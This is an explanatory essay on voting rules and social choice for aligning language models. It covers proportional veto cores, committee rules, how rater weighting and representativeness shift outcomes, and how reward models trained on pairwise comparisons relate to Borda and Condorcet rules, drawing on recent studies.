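Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) argue in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* that majority rule is unsuitable for finding common ground. In their example, a language model writes 99 neutral statements and one statement that insults a minority. If voters regard the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the Schulze voting rule elects the insult. The number of neutral statements makes no difference, because the rule ignores exact copies.

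Their alternative is the *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. A group T of raters can block a statement if there is a set S of statements that everyone in T prefers to it, and

$$\frac{|T|}{n} + \mu(S) > 1$$

where μ(S) is the share of all statements that belong to S. The core consists of the statements that no group can block. An insulted minority of 5% can block the insult, because it prefers the other 99% of statements and 5% + 99% is more than 100%.

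In the 55-30-15 example, with each of the six outputs counting equally, the core contains only a2:

| Output | Strongest objectors | Share of raters | Share of outputs they all prefer | Amount above 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | Group B | 30% | 83% | 13 points |
| a2 | No group can block it | – | – | 0 |
| a3 | Groups A and C | 70% | 33% | 3 points |
| b1 | Group A | 55% | 50% | 5 points |
| b2 | Group A | 55% | 67% | 22 points |
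| c1 | Group A | 55% | 83% | 38 points |

Chooi and colleagues call the amount in the last column the *critical ε*, and a lower value means that a statement is closer to common ground. By this measure, a2 is best, and the Borda winner b1 is better than the Condorcet winner a1. But a veto only protects a group from what it hates most and doesn't provide anything the group likes, and the minority gains little from a2. Group B gets its fifth choice instead of its sixth, and Group C likes a2 less than a1.

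The result also depends on how the outputs are weighted. If we weight each output by the share of raters who put it first, a1 gets 55%, b1 gets 30% and c1 gets 15%. Group A can then block everything except a1, since 55% + 55% is more than 100%. Groups B and C together reach only 45% + 45%, so they can block nothing, and a1 is the only output left in the core. In practice, members of a majority would write many different statements, and the minority could at least block the ones it disliked most.

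### Common ground among simulated personas

Chooi and colleagues tested the idea with simulated people. They took 100 personas at a time from a set of synthetic Americans, and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote one statement for each persona. The model then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. They used three topics on which the personas felt strongly (abortion, the Electoral College and healthcare) and three on which they didn't. They gave each voting rule only 20 personas and 20 statements, then measured the critical ε of its choice against the full 100 of each. They ran 40 elections per topic.

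On the topic of abortion, a veto rule that always picks from the core of its sample had an average critical ε of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for Borda and 1.1 for Schulze. Plurality, which picks the statement with the most first choices, had 8.7, which was worse than the 6.1 for a statement picked at random. The voting rules ranked in the same order on all six topics.

These figures are a much stronger reason to stop using plurality than to stop using Schulze. Schulze's average was about 1 point on abortion and 0.3 to 0.4 points on the other topics, so groups rarely had much reason to object to its choice. The argument against Schulze is mainly about what could happen in a bad case. Chooi and colleagues also tested the rules on real-world preference data from PrefLib, a public library of rankings, and again found that Borda did best among the standard rules and plurality did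 worst.

The veto rule did well with only 20 statements, at least for these personas, which is far fewer than its theory requires. A simple version draws statements at random and has randomly chosen voters delete their least favourite until one remains. Ensuring a critical ε of at most 10 points with 95% confidence takes about 10,800 statements by the paper's formula.

The researchers also asked a GPT model to write common-ground statements itself, with no vote. This worked well with a mixed group of personas but badly when all of them were conservative. Here are the averages for abortion, in percentage points:

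| Method | Mixed personas | Conservative personas |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model told only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Model shown 20 statements | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| Model shown descriptions of the 20 voters | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 17.5 |

Abortion was the extreme case, but the comparison is worrying if a model is to summarise a group's views without a vote. Even when given 20 statements written for conservative personas, the model wrote a statement that did worse than a random one. Voting corrected for this because it used the rankings directly. But a language model also produced the rankings, and real conservatives might rank the statements differently.

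### How minority views fared with real people

Tessler and colleagues partly answer the charge of majority rule. They ran the Habermas Machine with 5,734 participants and report that successful statements "incorporated dissenting voices while respecting the majority position". To measure this, they converted each participant's opinion and the winning statement into lists of numbers representing their meaning, then estimated how much each opinion contributed to the statement. Minority opinions contributed noticeably.

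The weight given to minority views also changed during the process. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that the first statements reflected majority and minority views roughly in proportion to their numbers, while the versions written after participants' criticisms gave the minority more than its share. The criticisms probably mattered more to this change than the voting rule, since the Schulze method picked the winner both times.

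*Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*, a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, also compares the machine's statements with those of human mediators. Participants preferred the machine's statements 56% of the time and found them clearer and better at presenting the majority position. The two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in including the minority position.

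Chooi and colleagues reply that these are averages, so they guarantee nothing to the minority in a particular group. The measurement has a problem too, because a statement can resemble the minority's opinion by describing an objection and then rejecting it, and the minority might not accept that as common ground. It would be better to ask minority participants how far they endorse the final text, and to compare Schulze with a veto rule on the same drafts.

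A newer system, *Habermolt* (2026), keeps the Schulze rule but has AI agents vote on behalf of their users. An agent can also add its own statement if it judges that an important position is missing. This could fill gaps in the list of candidates, but only those an agent identifies.

### Several statements instead of one

A group that doesn't have to agree on one text could publish a short list of statements. *Generative social choice* uses a language model to write such a list from participants' own words, so the rule can choose any statement the model could write. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes this approach as combining language models with guarantees of justified representation.

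Suppose there are 100 participants and room for five statements, so each statement should serve 20 people. One approach is to search for the statement that most pleases some group of 20 people, judged by the group's least satisfied member. The system adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside, and repeats the search with the rest.

This gives a guarantee like justified representation. If any 20 people would all rate a certain statement at least 4 out of 5, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 4 or higher. Until the system sets aside the first of these people, all 20 are available, so it could choose their statement. If it chooses another one instead, the 20 people it serves, including that first member, must all rate that one at least 4 as well.

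The proof assumes that the system can find the best statement in each round and accurately predict how people would rate it. Chooi and colleagues point out that this search is much harder than drawing random statements from a model. The guarantee fails if the language model never generates the statement that a religious minority would like, or wrongly predicts that its members will be happy with a secular one.

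### Several rankings instead of several outputs

A developer might also want to keep a few different views of what counts as a good answer, for example by training three reward models instead of one. *Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (Halpern, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies how to reduce n rankings to k so that the smaller set still represents the raters. The work is purely theoretical and has not been tried on raters or models.

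They consider three conditions. In each of them, a pattern that appears in at least t·n/k of the raters' rankings must appear in at least t of the k output rankings:

- *Positional proportionality* covers how often a candidate appears in the top ℓ places.
- *Pairwise proportionality* covers how often one candidate comes above another.
- *PSC for rankings* covers how often the same set of candidates fills the top places, in any order.

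In the 55-30-15 example with k = 3, one copy of each group's ranking satisfies all three conditions. Two copies of Group A's ranking and one of Group B's also satisfy them, so the conditions don't determine whether the majority should get one reward model or two. Three copies of Group A's ranking fail because 45 raters put b1, b2 and c1 in the top three places and Group A's ranking doesn't.

Positional proportionality and PSC can each always be satisfied. The proof for PSC treats a ranking as a path from the set containing its top candidate to the set containing its top two, and so on. To reduce 100 rankings to three, we send 3/100 of a unit of flow along each rater's path. The set {b1, b2, c1} then receives 45 × 3/100 = 1.35 units, because 45 raters have those candidates as their top three. A standard theorem about network flows lets us replace these fractions with three whole paths, without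 any set falling below its original amount rounded down. The three paths are the new rankings, so at least one of them passes through {b1, b2, c1}.

Pairwise proportionality can be impossible if k is at least 2 and there are at least k + 2 raters. The paper's smallest case reduces four rankings to two and uses 24 candidates. A computer search found no such case with seven candidates or fewer, so the problem may be rare for short lists.

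A more serious weakness is that preserving pairwise shares can leave a group unrepresented. Suppose two raters rank x ≻ y ≻ z, one ranks y ≻ z ≻ x and one ranks z ≻ x ≻ y. The two rankings y ≻ x ≻ z and z ≻ x ≻ y satisfy pairwise proportionality, but neither puts x first, although half the raters do. A developer who checks only that a set of reward models reproduces the pairwise shares could miss this omission.

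Relaxing the pairwise condition by a factor of two makes it always possible to satisfy, but only because it becomes so weak. For k = 2, any ranking paired with its exact reverse would satisfy it, even if every rater had the same ranking.

### Experiments still to be done

None of these studies compares a Gehrlein-stable committee with a proportional one on complete rankings from real raters. The closest is the experiment with questions in five languages, but its voters were the questions, and its ballots recorded only whether each answer was right or wrong. The Arena simulation used human votes to set its central rankings but generated each user's ranking from a formula.

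A small version of the missing test could use the complete rankings of four answers from OpenAI's *Collective alignment* project. With two seats, each prompt has only six possible committees, so a researcher could find the Gehrlein-stable pair where one exists and the pairs that satisfy PSC, then count how many raters prefer a rejected answer to both members. This would show how often the two approaches conflict on ordinary prompts and how many raters the conflict affects.

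Researchers can't tell from rankings alone whether the difference matters to users. They would have to offer people the menus each rule produces, then record which replies people choose and whether those in the minority find any reply acceptable.

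## When is one rater not one voter?

Committee rules base their quotas on numbers of people. Group B gets a Droop seat in the 55-30-15 example because it has 30 of the 100 raters. Counting this way makes sense only if each rater casts one complete ballot and the raters resemble the people who will live with the result. Theoretical work on RLHF often assumes something similar. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025), for example, picks a rater uniformly at random for each comparison, so everyone contributes equally on average. Real datasets depart from these assumptions in several ways, and each can change which committee a developer selects.

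### Incomplete ballots

Zhang and colleagues compare their own dataset, Community Alignment, with two earlier ones:

| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Median per rater | Links comparisons to raters? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2022) | 115 | 169,352 | Unknown | No |
| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 | 27,172 | 19 | Yes |
| Community Alignment (2025) | 3,603 | 233,319 | 67 | Yes |

The public version of the Anthropic dataset doesn't show which comparisons came from the same person, so nobody can reconstruct even a partial ballot from it. PRISM and Community Alignment do show this, but their ballots are incomplete. The average PRISM participant rated 14 of the 21 models. Community Alignment raters pick the best of four answers, which reveals their first choice but not how they rank the other three. With Community Alignment, a developer can check whether a quota of raters share a favourite, but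 not whether a quota have the same top two answers in different orders. Halpern and colleagues likewise mention that their theory of ranking compression starts from complete rankings, which ordinary RLHF data doesn't provide.

When a rater's ranking of six outputs is missing, eight yes-or-no comparisons can't always determine it, because there are 720 possible rankings but only 256 possible sets of answers.

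The number of raters per prompt matters too. Community Alignment has 2,582 prompts with at least ten raters each, which is unusually many for this kind of data, but ten raters can still be too few to represent a minority reliably. Suppose Group B makes up 30% of the population and the developer has three seats to fill. With ten raters, the Droop quota is three, and a random sample contains fewer than three people from Group B about 38% of the time. With 100 raters, the group falls short of the quota 16% of the time, and with 1,000 it almost never does.

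### Some raters answer far more questions

About 20 crowdworkers supplied roughly 80% of the comparisons that Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected at Anthropic for *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. If the other 20% came from the remaining 95 raters in the table, each of those 20 counted, on average, as much as 19 of the others.

A much smaller imbalance is enough to cost a group its seat. Suppose raters in groups A and C give 20 comparisons each, and those in Group B give 8:

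| Group | Raters | Comparisons each | Total | Share of raters | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 20 | 1,100 | 55% | 67.1% |
| B | 30 | 8 | 240 | 30% | 14.6% |
| C | 15 | 20 | 300 | 15% | 18.3% |

Group B is above the Droop threshold of 25% if we count people and well below it if we count comparisons. If we weight each ballot by the number of comparisons its rater gave and run STV again, the quota is 411 votes out of 1,640. Outputs a1 and a2 win the first two seats, and their 278 surplus votes transfer to a3. Output c1 has 300 votes, b1 has 240 and b2 has none, so STV eliminates b2 and then b1. The votes for b1 transfer to c1, which wins the last seat. The committee is {a1, a2, c1} instead of {a1, a2, b1}. All 30 raters in Group B prefer b1 to every member of the new committee, so it is not locally stable at the Droop quota of 26 raters.

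The problem is even worse for the Hare version of PSC. Groups B and C together supply 32.9% of the comparisons, just short of the third they need for a seat, so they lose their joint claim to one. The committee {a1, a2, a3} then passes, although it fails when each rater counts once.

The result of ordinary reward modelling also changes. If each group spreads its comparisons evenly over the 15 pairs, a1's average win rate rises from 61% to 74% and b1's falls from 64% to 56%, so the reward model now ranks a1 first instead of b1.

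The Gehrlein-stable committee stays the same here because Group A already had a majority, but that majority is fragile. If each rater in Group A gave 16 comparisons and everyone else gave 20, Group A would supply 880 of the 1,780 comparisons, or 49.4%. All nine majorities between the a's and the other outputs would reverse, and the stable committee would be {b1, b2, c1}, the three outputs that 55 of the 100 raters like least.

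The obvious correction is to give each comparison a weight of 1/k, where k is the number of comparisons its rater supplied. The groups' total weights are then 55, 30 and 15 again. This costs some precision, because more of the result depends on Group B's few answers. The usual measure is the effective sample size,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

where wᵢ is the weight of comparison i. It comes to about 1,380 here, so the developer loses about 16% of the 1,640 comparisons' worth of information, treating the comparisons as independent. That seems a modest price for restoring a group's seat.

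Counting each annotator equally, instead of each pair, may change little in practice. When *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) calculated the average for each category of cases both ways, the results differed by less than one point. But this shows only that prolific raters gave similar results to the others on that measure. The correction matters when prolific raters have different preferences from the others.

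It also fails if groups mostly compare different pairs. If Group B's raters mostly compared b1 with b2, they would still have too little weight in the comparison of a1 with b1. Arena corrects for a related imbalance. Haghtalab and colleagues explain that its published method divides each vote's contribution by the chance that the site would show that pair of models. This stops frequently shown pairs from dominating the scores, but it doesn't reduce the extra weight of raters who vote often.

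### Estimating group sizes from pooled comparisons

Weighting by rater requires knowing who gave each comparison. In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to represent groups in proportion to their size without that information, using a method called *population-proportional alignment*. It gives each output a probability instead of selecting a committee, and it treats all raters with the same first choice as one group.

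Let wᵢ be the share of raters who put output yᵢ first. They prefer yᵢ to every other output, so wᵢ can't be larger than yᵢ's worst pairwise share:

$$w_i \le u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \succ y_j)$$

The method then makes each output's probability proportional to this upper bound:

$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the 55-30-15 example, the bounds add up to 175%:

| Output | True share of first choices | Upper bound | Probability |
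|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 55% | 55% | 31.4% |
| a2 | 0% | 30% | 17.1% |
| a3 | 0% | 30% | 17.1% |
| b1 | 30% | 45% | 25.7% |
| b2 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| c1 | 15% | 15% | 8.6% |

Each group's favourite gets at least 1/1.75, or 57%, of the group's true share. The developer can calculate this guarantee from the pairwise shares alone. Groups A and C get exactly this minimum, while group B gets 86% of its share. But a third of the probability goes to a2 and a3, which nobody ranks first.

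The method can't do much better, because pairwise shares don't determine how many people put each output first. Suppose Group C's 15 raters agreed with Group B that b1 ≻ b2 ≻ c1, and 15 raters in Group A moved c1 above b1 and b2 but kept the a's on top. Every pairwise share would stay the same, but nobody would put c1 first, and b1 would have 45% of the first choices instead of 30%. Kim and colleagues prove that in the worst case, where every pair of the M outputs ties, no method can guarantee each group more than 2/M of its share, which is a third when there are six outputs.

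### The four axioms and the Condorcet winner

Kim and colleagues prove that their method satisfies four conditions:

- *Monotonicity*: moving an output up some raters' rankings never lowers its probability.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if every rater prefers x to y, then x is at least as probable as y.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each group's favourite gets at least a fraction α of the group's share, where α is above zero and may depend on the preference profile.
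- *Population-bounded manipulability*: there is a limit, which rises with the group's size, on how probable a group can make its favourite by misreporting its other preferences.

Under this method, a group with share w cannot raise its favourite above (1 + w)/2. For a group of 30%, that limit is 65%, which is loose, but the paper also gives a tighter limit that depends on the pairwise shares. In the example, Group B could raise b1 from 26% to at most 39%.

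Standard RLHF satisfies only the first two conditions, and maximal lotteries satisfy only Pareto efficiency. Drawing a rater at random and using their favourite satisfies all four, but a developer can't do this with pooled comparisons alone.

Proportional alignment conflicts directly with choosing the Condorcet winner. If 55% of raters prefer x to y and there are no other outputs, a rule that always picks the Condorcet winner gives y a probability of zero, so the other 45% get nothing. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting, β, that lets the developer move between the two aims:

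$$\pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i e^{\beta u_i}}{\sum_j u_j e^{\beta u_j}}$$

At β = 0 this is the original method. As β grows, all the probability moves to the output with the highest bound, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one. The smallest group loses its share first. At β = 10, a1 gets 72% and b1 still gets 22%, but c1 falls from 8.6% to 0.4%.

### How well it worked

The first experiment used 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The researchers drew 100,000 pairwise comparisons and measured how often a random person would prefer the method's choice to a random film. They also measured α, the smallest fraction of its share that any group received.

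| Method | Preferred to a random film | α |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | 77.8% | 0 |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0 |
| Proportional method, β = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Proportional method, highest β tested | 77.8% | 0 |

Giving every group about half its share or more lowered popularity by 18 percentage points. Misreporting was also less effective under the proportional method. When one group lied strategically, its favourite gained an average of 6.1 percentage points under RLHF, 1.2 under Nash learning and less than 0.1 under the proportional method at β = 1.

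The results for language models are much weaker. The researchers used comparisons from 1,000 simulated raters to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small model, to answer questions about its favourite colour. At β = 0, α was 0.088. It was zero for direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common alternative to RLHF that needs no separate reward model. But choosing one of the ten colours uniformly at random would give an α of at least 0.1, because no group can contain more than 100% of the raters.

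In two further tests, GPT-4.1 wrote answers for two simulated groups with shares of 80% and 20%. When one group liked friendly answers and the other liked unfriendly ones, α was 0.50 for the proportional method and 0.38 for DPO. When the groups wanted different levels of expertise, α was 0.14 for the proportional method and 0.13 for DPO. Choosing between the two kinds of answer by coin toss would score 0.625. Kim and colleagues describe their experiments as initial evidence and say that measuring α in language models remains an open problem. The film experiment supports the theory, but there is not yet good reason to expect the method to make a chatbot proportional.

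The method also depends on every rater giving the same number of comparisons. If Group A's raters gave 16 each and everyone else gave 20, the upper bound for a1 would be 49.4%, which is below the true share of raters who put it first, 55%.

### Who rates, and who has to live with the result

Even accurate ballots can produce the wrong committee if the raters are unrepresentative. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) lets researchers study this problem because it links each rating to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed survey. Its 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, held 8,011 conversations with 21 models and rated the answers. The sample was broader than most, but it still leaned towards white, Western and educated people and included only English speakers.

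The models' ranking depended on who was rating. Compared with the overall ranking, one model dropped seven places among participants from Asia, and another gained seven among those from Africa. Some of this could be noise or a difference in topics, since people chose their own prompts. Older participants, for example, talked about elections and travel more than younger ones did. But Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people persisted within clusters of the same prompt, such as one in which seven religious and seven non-religious participants had all asked whether God exists.

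They also tested what happens when a small panel picks one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels from the British and American samples, let each panel choose its highest-rated model, and measured how the rest of the sample would have rated it. Smaller panels were more likely to make a poor choice. In the American sample, panels of 100 white people appeared to choose better for the population as a whole than representative panels of 100, so a developer who checked only the average rating would have preferred the all-white panels. But those panels appeared to choose worse for people who weren't white.

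For *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had a larger sample of 23,404 participants in the US and UK compare 28 models. They work at Prolific, a company that recruits people for studies, and they recruited from 22 groups defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. Preferences differed most by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the UK, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

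These differences in average rankings make age imbalance in a rating pool a serious concern, though they don't show whether a quota of older people preferred one rejected model to a whole committee. Many rating pools are unbalanced by age. In the 1,095-person study behind *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025), 73% of participants were 40 or younger, and at most 49 people were over 60.

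A developer also has to decide which population the raters should match. Petrova and colleagues adjust their results to the census, which includes people who never use a chatbot. Users also differ in what they use chatbots for, and *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026) found that age was the most consistent predictor of how regular users interact with language models. Suppose Group B consists mostly of older people and makes up 30% of adults but only 20% of users. Under the Droop quota, it earns one of three seats if the raters match all adults and none if they match users. Matching users seems right for a menu of writing styles, but it is harder to defend for a model's behaviour on elections or public health, where the answers can affect people who never asked the question.

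It is also not obvious what counts as one user. Haghtalab and colleagues treat each combination of person and task as a separate type, so a person's preferences can vary by task. That makes the theory consistent, but each type's share then depends on how often people use the chatbot for that task. Weighting by use can be reasonable, since heavy users see more of the outputs. The number of comparisons someone gives is a poor substitute for use, because it mostly measures their willingness to answer questions.

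### Reweighting and quotas

If the pool has too few older people, the developer can give each of them more weight. Suppose people over 60 make up 25% of the intended users, and the pool is the one with 1,095 raters and 49 people over 60. Each of the 49 must count for 5.6 raters, and everybody else for about 0.8. The effective sample size falls to about 550, half the original. More importantly, 49 people make up a quarter of the weighted electorate, so a few unusual ones could create or remove a quota.

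Recruiting by quota avoids such large weights but costs more. PRISM's designers used quotas for age, gender and ethnicity in the UK and US, with 300 people in each country. *PRISM-X* (2026), a follow-up study, points out that they could do this only where such matching was feasible. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average, which comes to about £16,000 for all 1,500 before fees. Community Alignment paid between $28 and $90 an hour. Its subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity contain 2,215 of its 3,603 raters, so using only those subsets excludes more than a third of the raters.

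Quotas become impractical when they cover combinations of traits. Three age groups, four ethnic groups and three political groups make 36 combinations, so a sample of 300 Americans would average about eight people in each. Petrova and colleagues instead balance each trait separately, estimate an adjustment for each group, and add the adjustments. Adding them assumes that being over 55 shifts someone's preferences in the same way whatever their ethnicity or politics.

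The recruitment also gave some people more than one vote. A young Hispanic Democrat could take part three times, once for each group, and be paid each time. The statistical model separates the effects of the three traits but has no term for the individual, so it treats those three judgements as if they came from three people with the same background.

Both remedies work only for the traits the developer chose to record. The 55-30-15 example could be about secular and religious replies, but Petrova and colleagues did not recruit or adjust by religion. If Group B were underrepresented to the same extent in every age, ethnic and political group, weighting by those traits would leave it just as underrepresented.

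### Rater identifiers and privacy

Committee rules don't need demographic labels, because the members of a solid coalition don't have to share an age or a religion. A random identifier for each rater is enough to link that person's answers. Such identifiers are more useful than demographic profiles for checking local stability or PSC, and they reveal less about people.

A long record of someone's choices can help identify them even without a name. The risk of identification is greater when a dataset also contains conversations and personal details. Kirk and colleagues replaced participants' identifiers with pseudonyms, checked the text for personal information and banned attempts to identify people, but they acknowledge that "privacy risks remain". Someone who discusses abortion and also gives their age, religion and country of birth may be easy to recognise. A developer could reduce the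 risk by storing rankings separately from conversations and publishing only the results of the stability checks.

Identifiers also let developers judge the raters, which can harm minorities. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes using each user's past choices to estimate how attentive they are, on the assumption that attentive users will prefer the stronger of two models more often, while casual users may choose at random. Filtering out inattentive users could remove a lot of careless answers, but a person who consistently likes the weaker model's style, perhaps because it is more willing to mention faith, could look careless too. If the developer discards that person's answers, the filter removes the disagreement that a committee is supposed to represent. Checking whether people give the same answer when asked twice would be a safer test of attention, because it doesn't assume which answer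 is right.

Developers who shrink a dataset to save money should remove whole raters instead of individual comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) does this with MultiPref, which has 227 raters, because sampling individual comparisons could leave some raters with only one each. Removing whole raters preserves the partial ballots of those who remain, but it leaves fewer people in the electorate.

Identifiers can't show which groups are missing from the pool, so a developer still needs some demographic information. The developer can collect it in a separate survey of the pool without linking it to anyone's answers.

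## What is left of the guarantees when a reward model stands in for raters?

Even a well-balanced pool of raters can compare only a tiny part of what a language model writes. Developers therefore train a reward model on the comparisons they have and use its scores for everything else. The scores put the outputs in a single order, so a committee rule that uses them has only one ranking to work with, as if there were a single voter.

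A reward model that stands in for the raters is a single voter, so the majority graph is its own ranking and can't contain a cycle. Unless scores tie, a strongly Gehrlein-stable committee exists at every size k and consists of the k highest-scoring outputs. This committee is also locally stable and satisfies PSC, because it contains the only voter's k favourites. It would pass all these tests whether the real raters agreed completely or split 55 to 45, so the developer learns nothing about the raters from a pass. How well the top k represents a minority depends on how training turned people's comparisons into scores.

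### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result mentioned earlier, that a Bradley–Terry fit to evenly sampled pairs orders outputs by their Borda scores. To see why, write p(x, y) for the share of raters who prefer x to y, and σ(t) for 1/(1 + e^(−t)). Raising x's score slightly changes the total penalty in proportion to the gap between x's predicted wins and its actual wins. At the best fit, that gap is zero for every output:

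$$\sum_{y \ne x} \sigma(r(x) - r(y)) = \sum_{y \ne x} p(x, y)$$

The right-hand side is x's Borda total. If x scores higher than another output, the terms on the left are larger for x, so its Borda total is larger too. Each head-to-head result affects the scores only through this total, so an output can lose a majority vote to a rival and still score higher.

Suppose 60 raters rank a1 ≻ a2 ≻ b ≻ c, 40 rank b ≻ c ≻ a1 ≻ a2, and the committee has two seats. Each row of the table below shows how many raters prefer one output to each of the others.

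| | a1 | a2 | b | c | Borda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | – | 100 | 60 | 60 | 220 |
| **a2** | 0 | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| **b** | 40 | 40 | – | 100 | 180 |
| **c** | 40 | 40 | 0 | – | 80 |

The reward model picks {a1, b}, which contains every rater's first choice and is the only pair that satisfies PSC at the Droop quota. The Gehrlein-stable committee is {a1, a2}, because a1 and a2 each beat b and c by 60 to 40. That committee gives the 40 raters their two least favourite outputs, so the pooled scores represent the minority much better than majority rule does here.

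That advantage depends on the other outputs on the list, as b1's Borda win did in the 55-30-15 example. If a3 replaced c and everyone ranked it just below a2, the reward model would pick {a1, a2}.

The majority could also take the seat back by misreporting their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. If 50 of the 60 raters claimed to prefer c to b, and 15 of them claimed to prefer a2 to a1, the totals would be 205 for a1, 135 for a2, and 130 each for b and c. Anonymous raters would struggle to coordinate this, but an organised campaign might manage it.

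In other electorates the scores don't help the minority. In the earlier profile P, where 60 raters rank a ≻ b ≻ c and 40 rank c ≻ b ≻ a, the totals are 120, 100 and 80 for a, b and c, so the 40 lose their favourite. In the 501–499 election, the totals fall in steps of 2 from 9,519 for c1 to 9,481 for c20, so the ten highest-scoring outputs are the same ten as in the Gehrlein-stable committee. Although pooled scores can help a minority, they don't guarantee representation even to 49.9% of raters.

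Comparisons also leave out how much a choice matters to someone. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Poorer students may need that information to afford college, but each of their comparisons counts the same as anyone else's. They prove that no method can always work out from comparisons alone which answer has the higher average benefit.

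### Training on majority labels

The Borda result assumes that the training data preserves the split between raters. A developer who has several labels for each pair may instead keep only the majority's answer. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, prove that the scores then rank outputs by their number of majority wins. Strong-NED uses the same count, so the top k scores form the Gehrlein-stable committee whenever one exists. In the example with four outputs, a1 has three wins, a2 two, b one and c none, so the committee changes from {a1, b} to {a1, a2}. The 40 raters therefore lose their seat when the developer settles disagreements by majority vote before training, even if the developer only means to clean the data.

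Xiao and colleagues think that developers usually pay for just one label per pair. They prove that the fit then finds the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels, if there is one, and suggest that this helps explain why RLHF works well in practice. But that winner may not be the Condorcet winner among the raters. In the example, if a different random rater labels each pair, a1 has a 60% chance of beating b and the same chance of beating c, so it is the Condorcet winner of the recorded labels only 36% of the time. A real reward model also learns from many similar prompts at once, which averages over many single labels and probably moves the scores back towards the Borda count.

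### A good fit can still leave people out

Reward models don't choose each response's score freely. They first turn the prompt and response into an *embedding*, a list of numbers, and compute the score from that list, so two responses with the same embedding get the same score. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use this to split a reward model's avoidable error into two parts:

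$$\text{excess loss} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, \tilde p)\right]}_{\text{embedding loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde p \,\|\, \hat p)\right]}_{\text{agreement cost}}$$

Here p is the true share of raters who prefer one response to another, p̃ is that share averaged over all pairs with the same embedding, and p̂ is the reward model's prediction. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart.

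Take a cycle in which two thirds of raters prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x. If the embedding gives x and z the same numbers, the averaged shares are all 50%. Equal scores reproduce these shares exactly, so the whole error is embedding loss. If the embedding separates all three responses, the embedding loss is zero, but no scores can reproduce a cycle. The best fit is still three equal scores, so the whole error is agreement cost. The total error is about 0.057 per comparison in both cases.

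Dong and colleagues prove that as an embedding draws more distinctions, their lower limit on the embedding loss can only fall, while their limit on the agreement cost can only rise because more cycles become visible. They found the same pattern in people's ratings of jokes and rankings of sushi, where the total loss was often lowest for an embedding of intermediate size.

The intermediate optimum probably reflects how the researchers fitted or restricted the scores. If a richer embedding keeps all the distinctions of a coarser one, a flexible enough model can still produce the same scores, so the best achievable total can't get worse.

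The total loss is a poor guide to whether a minority is represented. Profile P has no cycle, and the best fit has a loss of only about 0.002 per comparison, yet its top two outputs leave out the favourite of 40% of the raters.

### Several reward models as voters

A developer can give a committee rule more than one voter by training several reward models, for example one for each demographic group, weighted by the group's size. This works if people within a group agree. Suppose the developer sorts raters by age, but the real division is between secular and religious raters, and every age group contains the same 55-30-15 mix. Each age group's model then learns the same Borda ranking, so the committee rule still has, in effect, only one voter.

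*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) raises similar objections to fixed groups. People who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and very small groups may provide too little data to train a model. The paper proposes an *ensemble*, a weighted set of reward models, that needs neither groups nor rater identifiers. The ensemble is *pairwise calibrated* if, for every pair of responses, the weighted share of models that prefer one response equals the share of raters who prefer it.

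Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard even for a single prompt with known pairwise shares, but a small ensemble can come close. If we could copy the preferences of K randomly chosen raters, their share on any pair would estimate the true share p with an average squared error of p(1 − p)/K, which is at most 1/(4K). So some set of 25 models has an average squared error of at most 0.01, or a typical error of about 10 percentage points. The developer has no such copies, so the paper's method trains the models one at a time, each on the error left by the earlier ones. In tests, these ensembles matched the raters' shares better than any single reward could.

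Many different ensembles match the same pairwise shares. The earlier profiles P and Q have identical shares, so an ensemble that copies either one is perfectly calibrated to both. Suppose the real raters are those in P but the ensemble copies Q. Then {a, b} has no objectors among the models, although 40% of the raters object to it. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that the true mix of raters can't be identified from pooled data, and they don't try to recover it.

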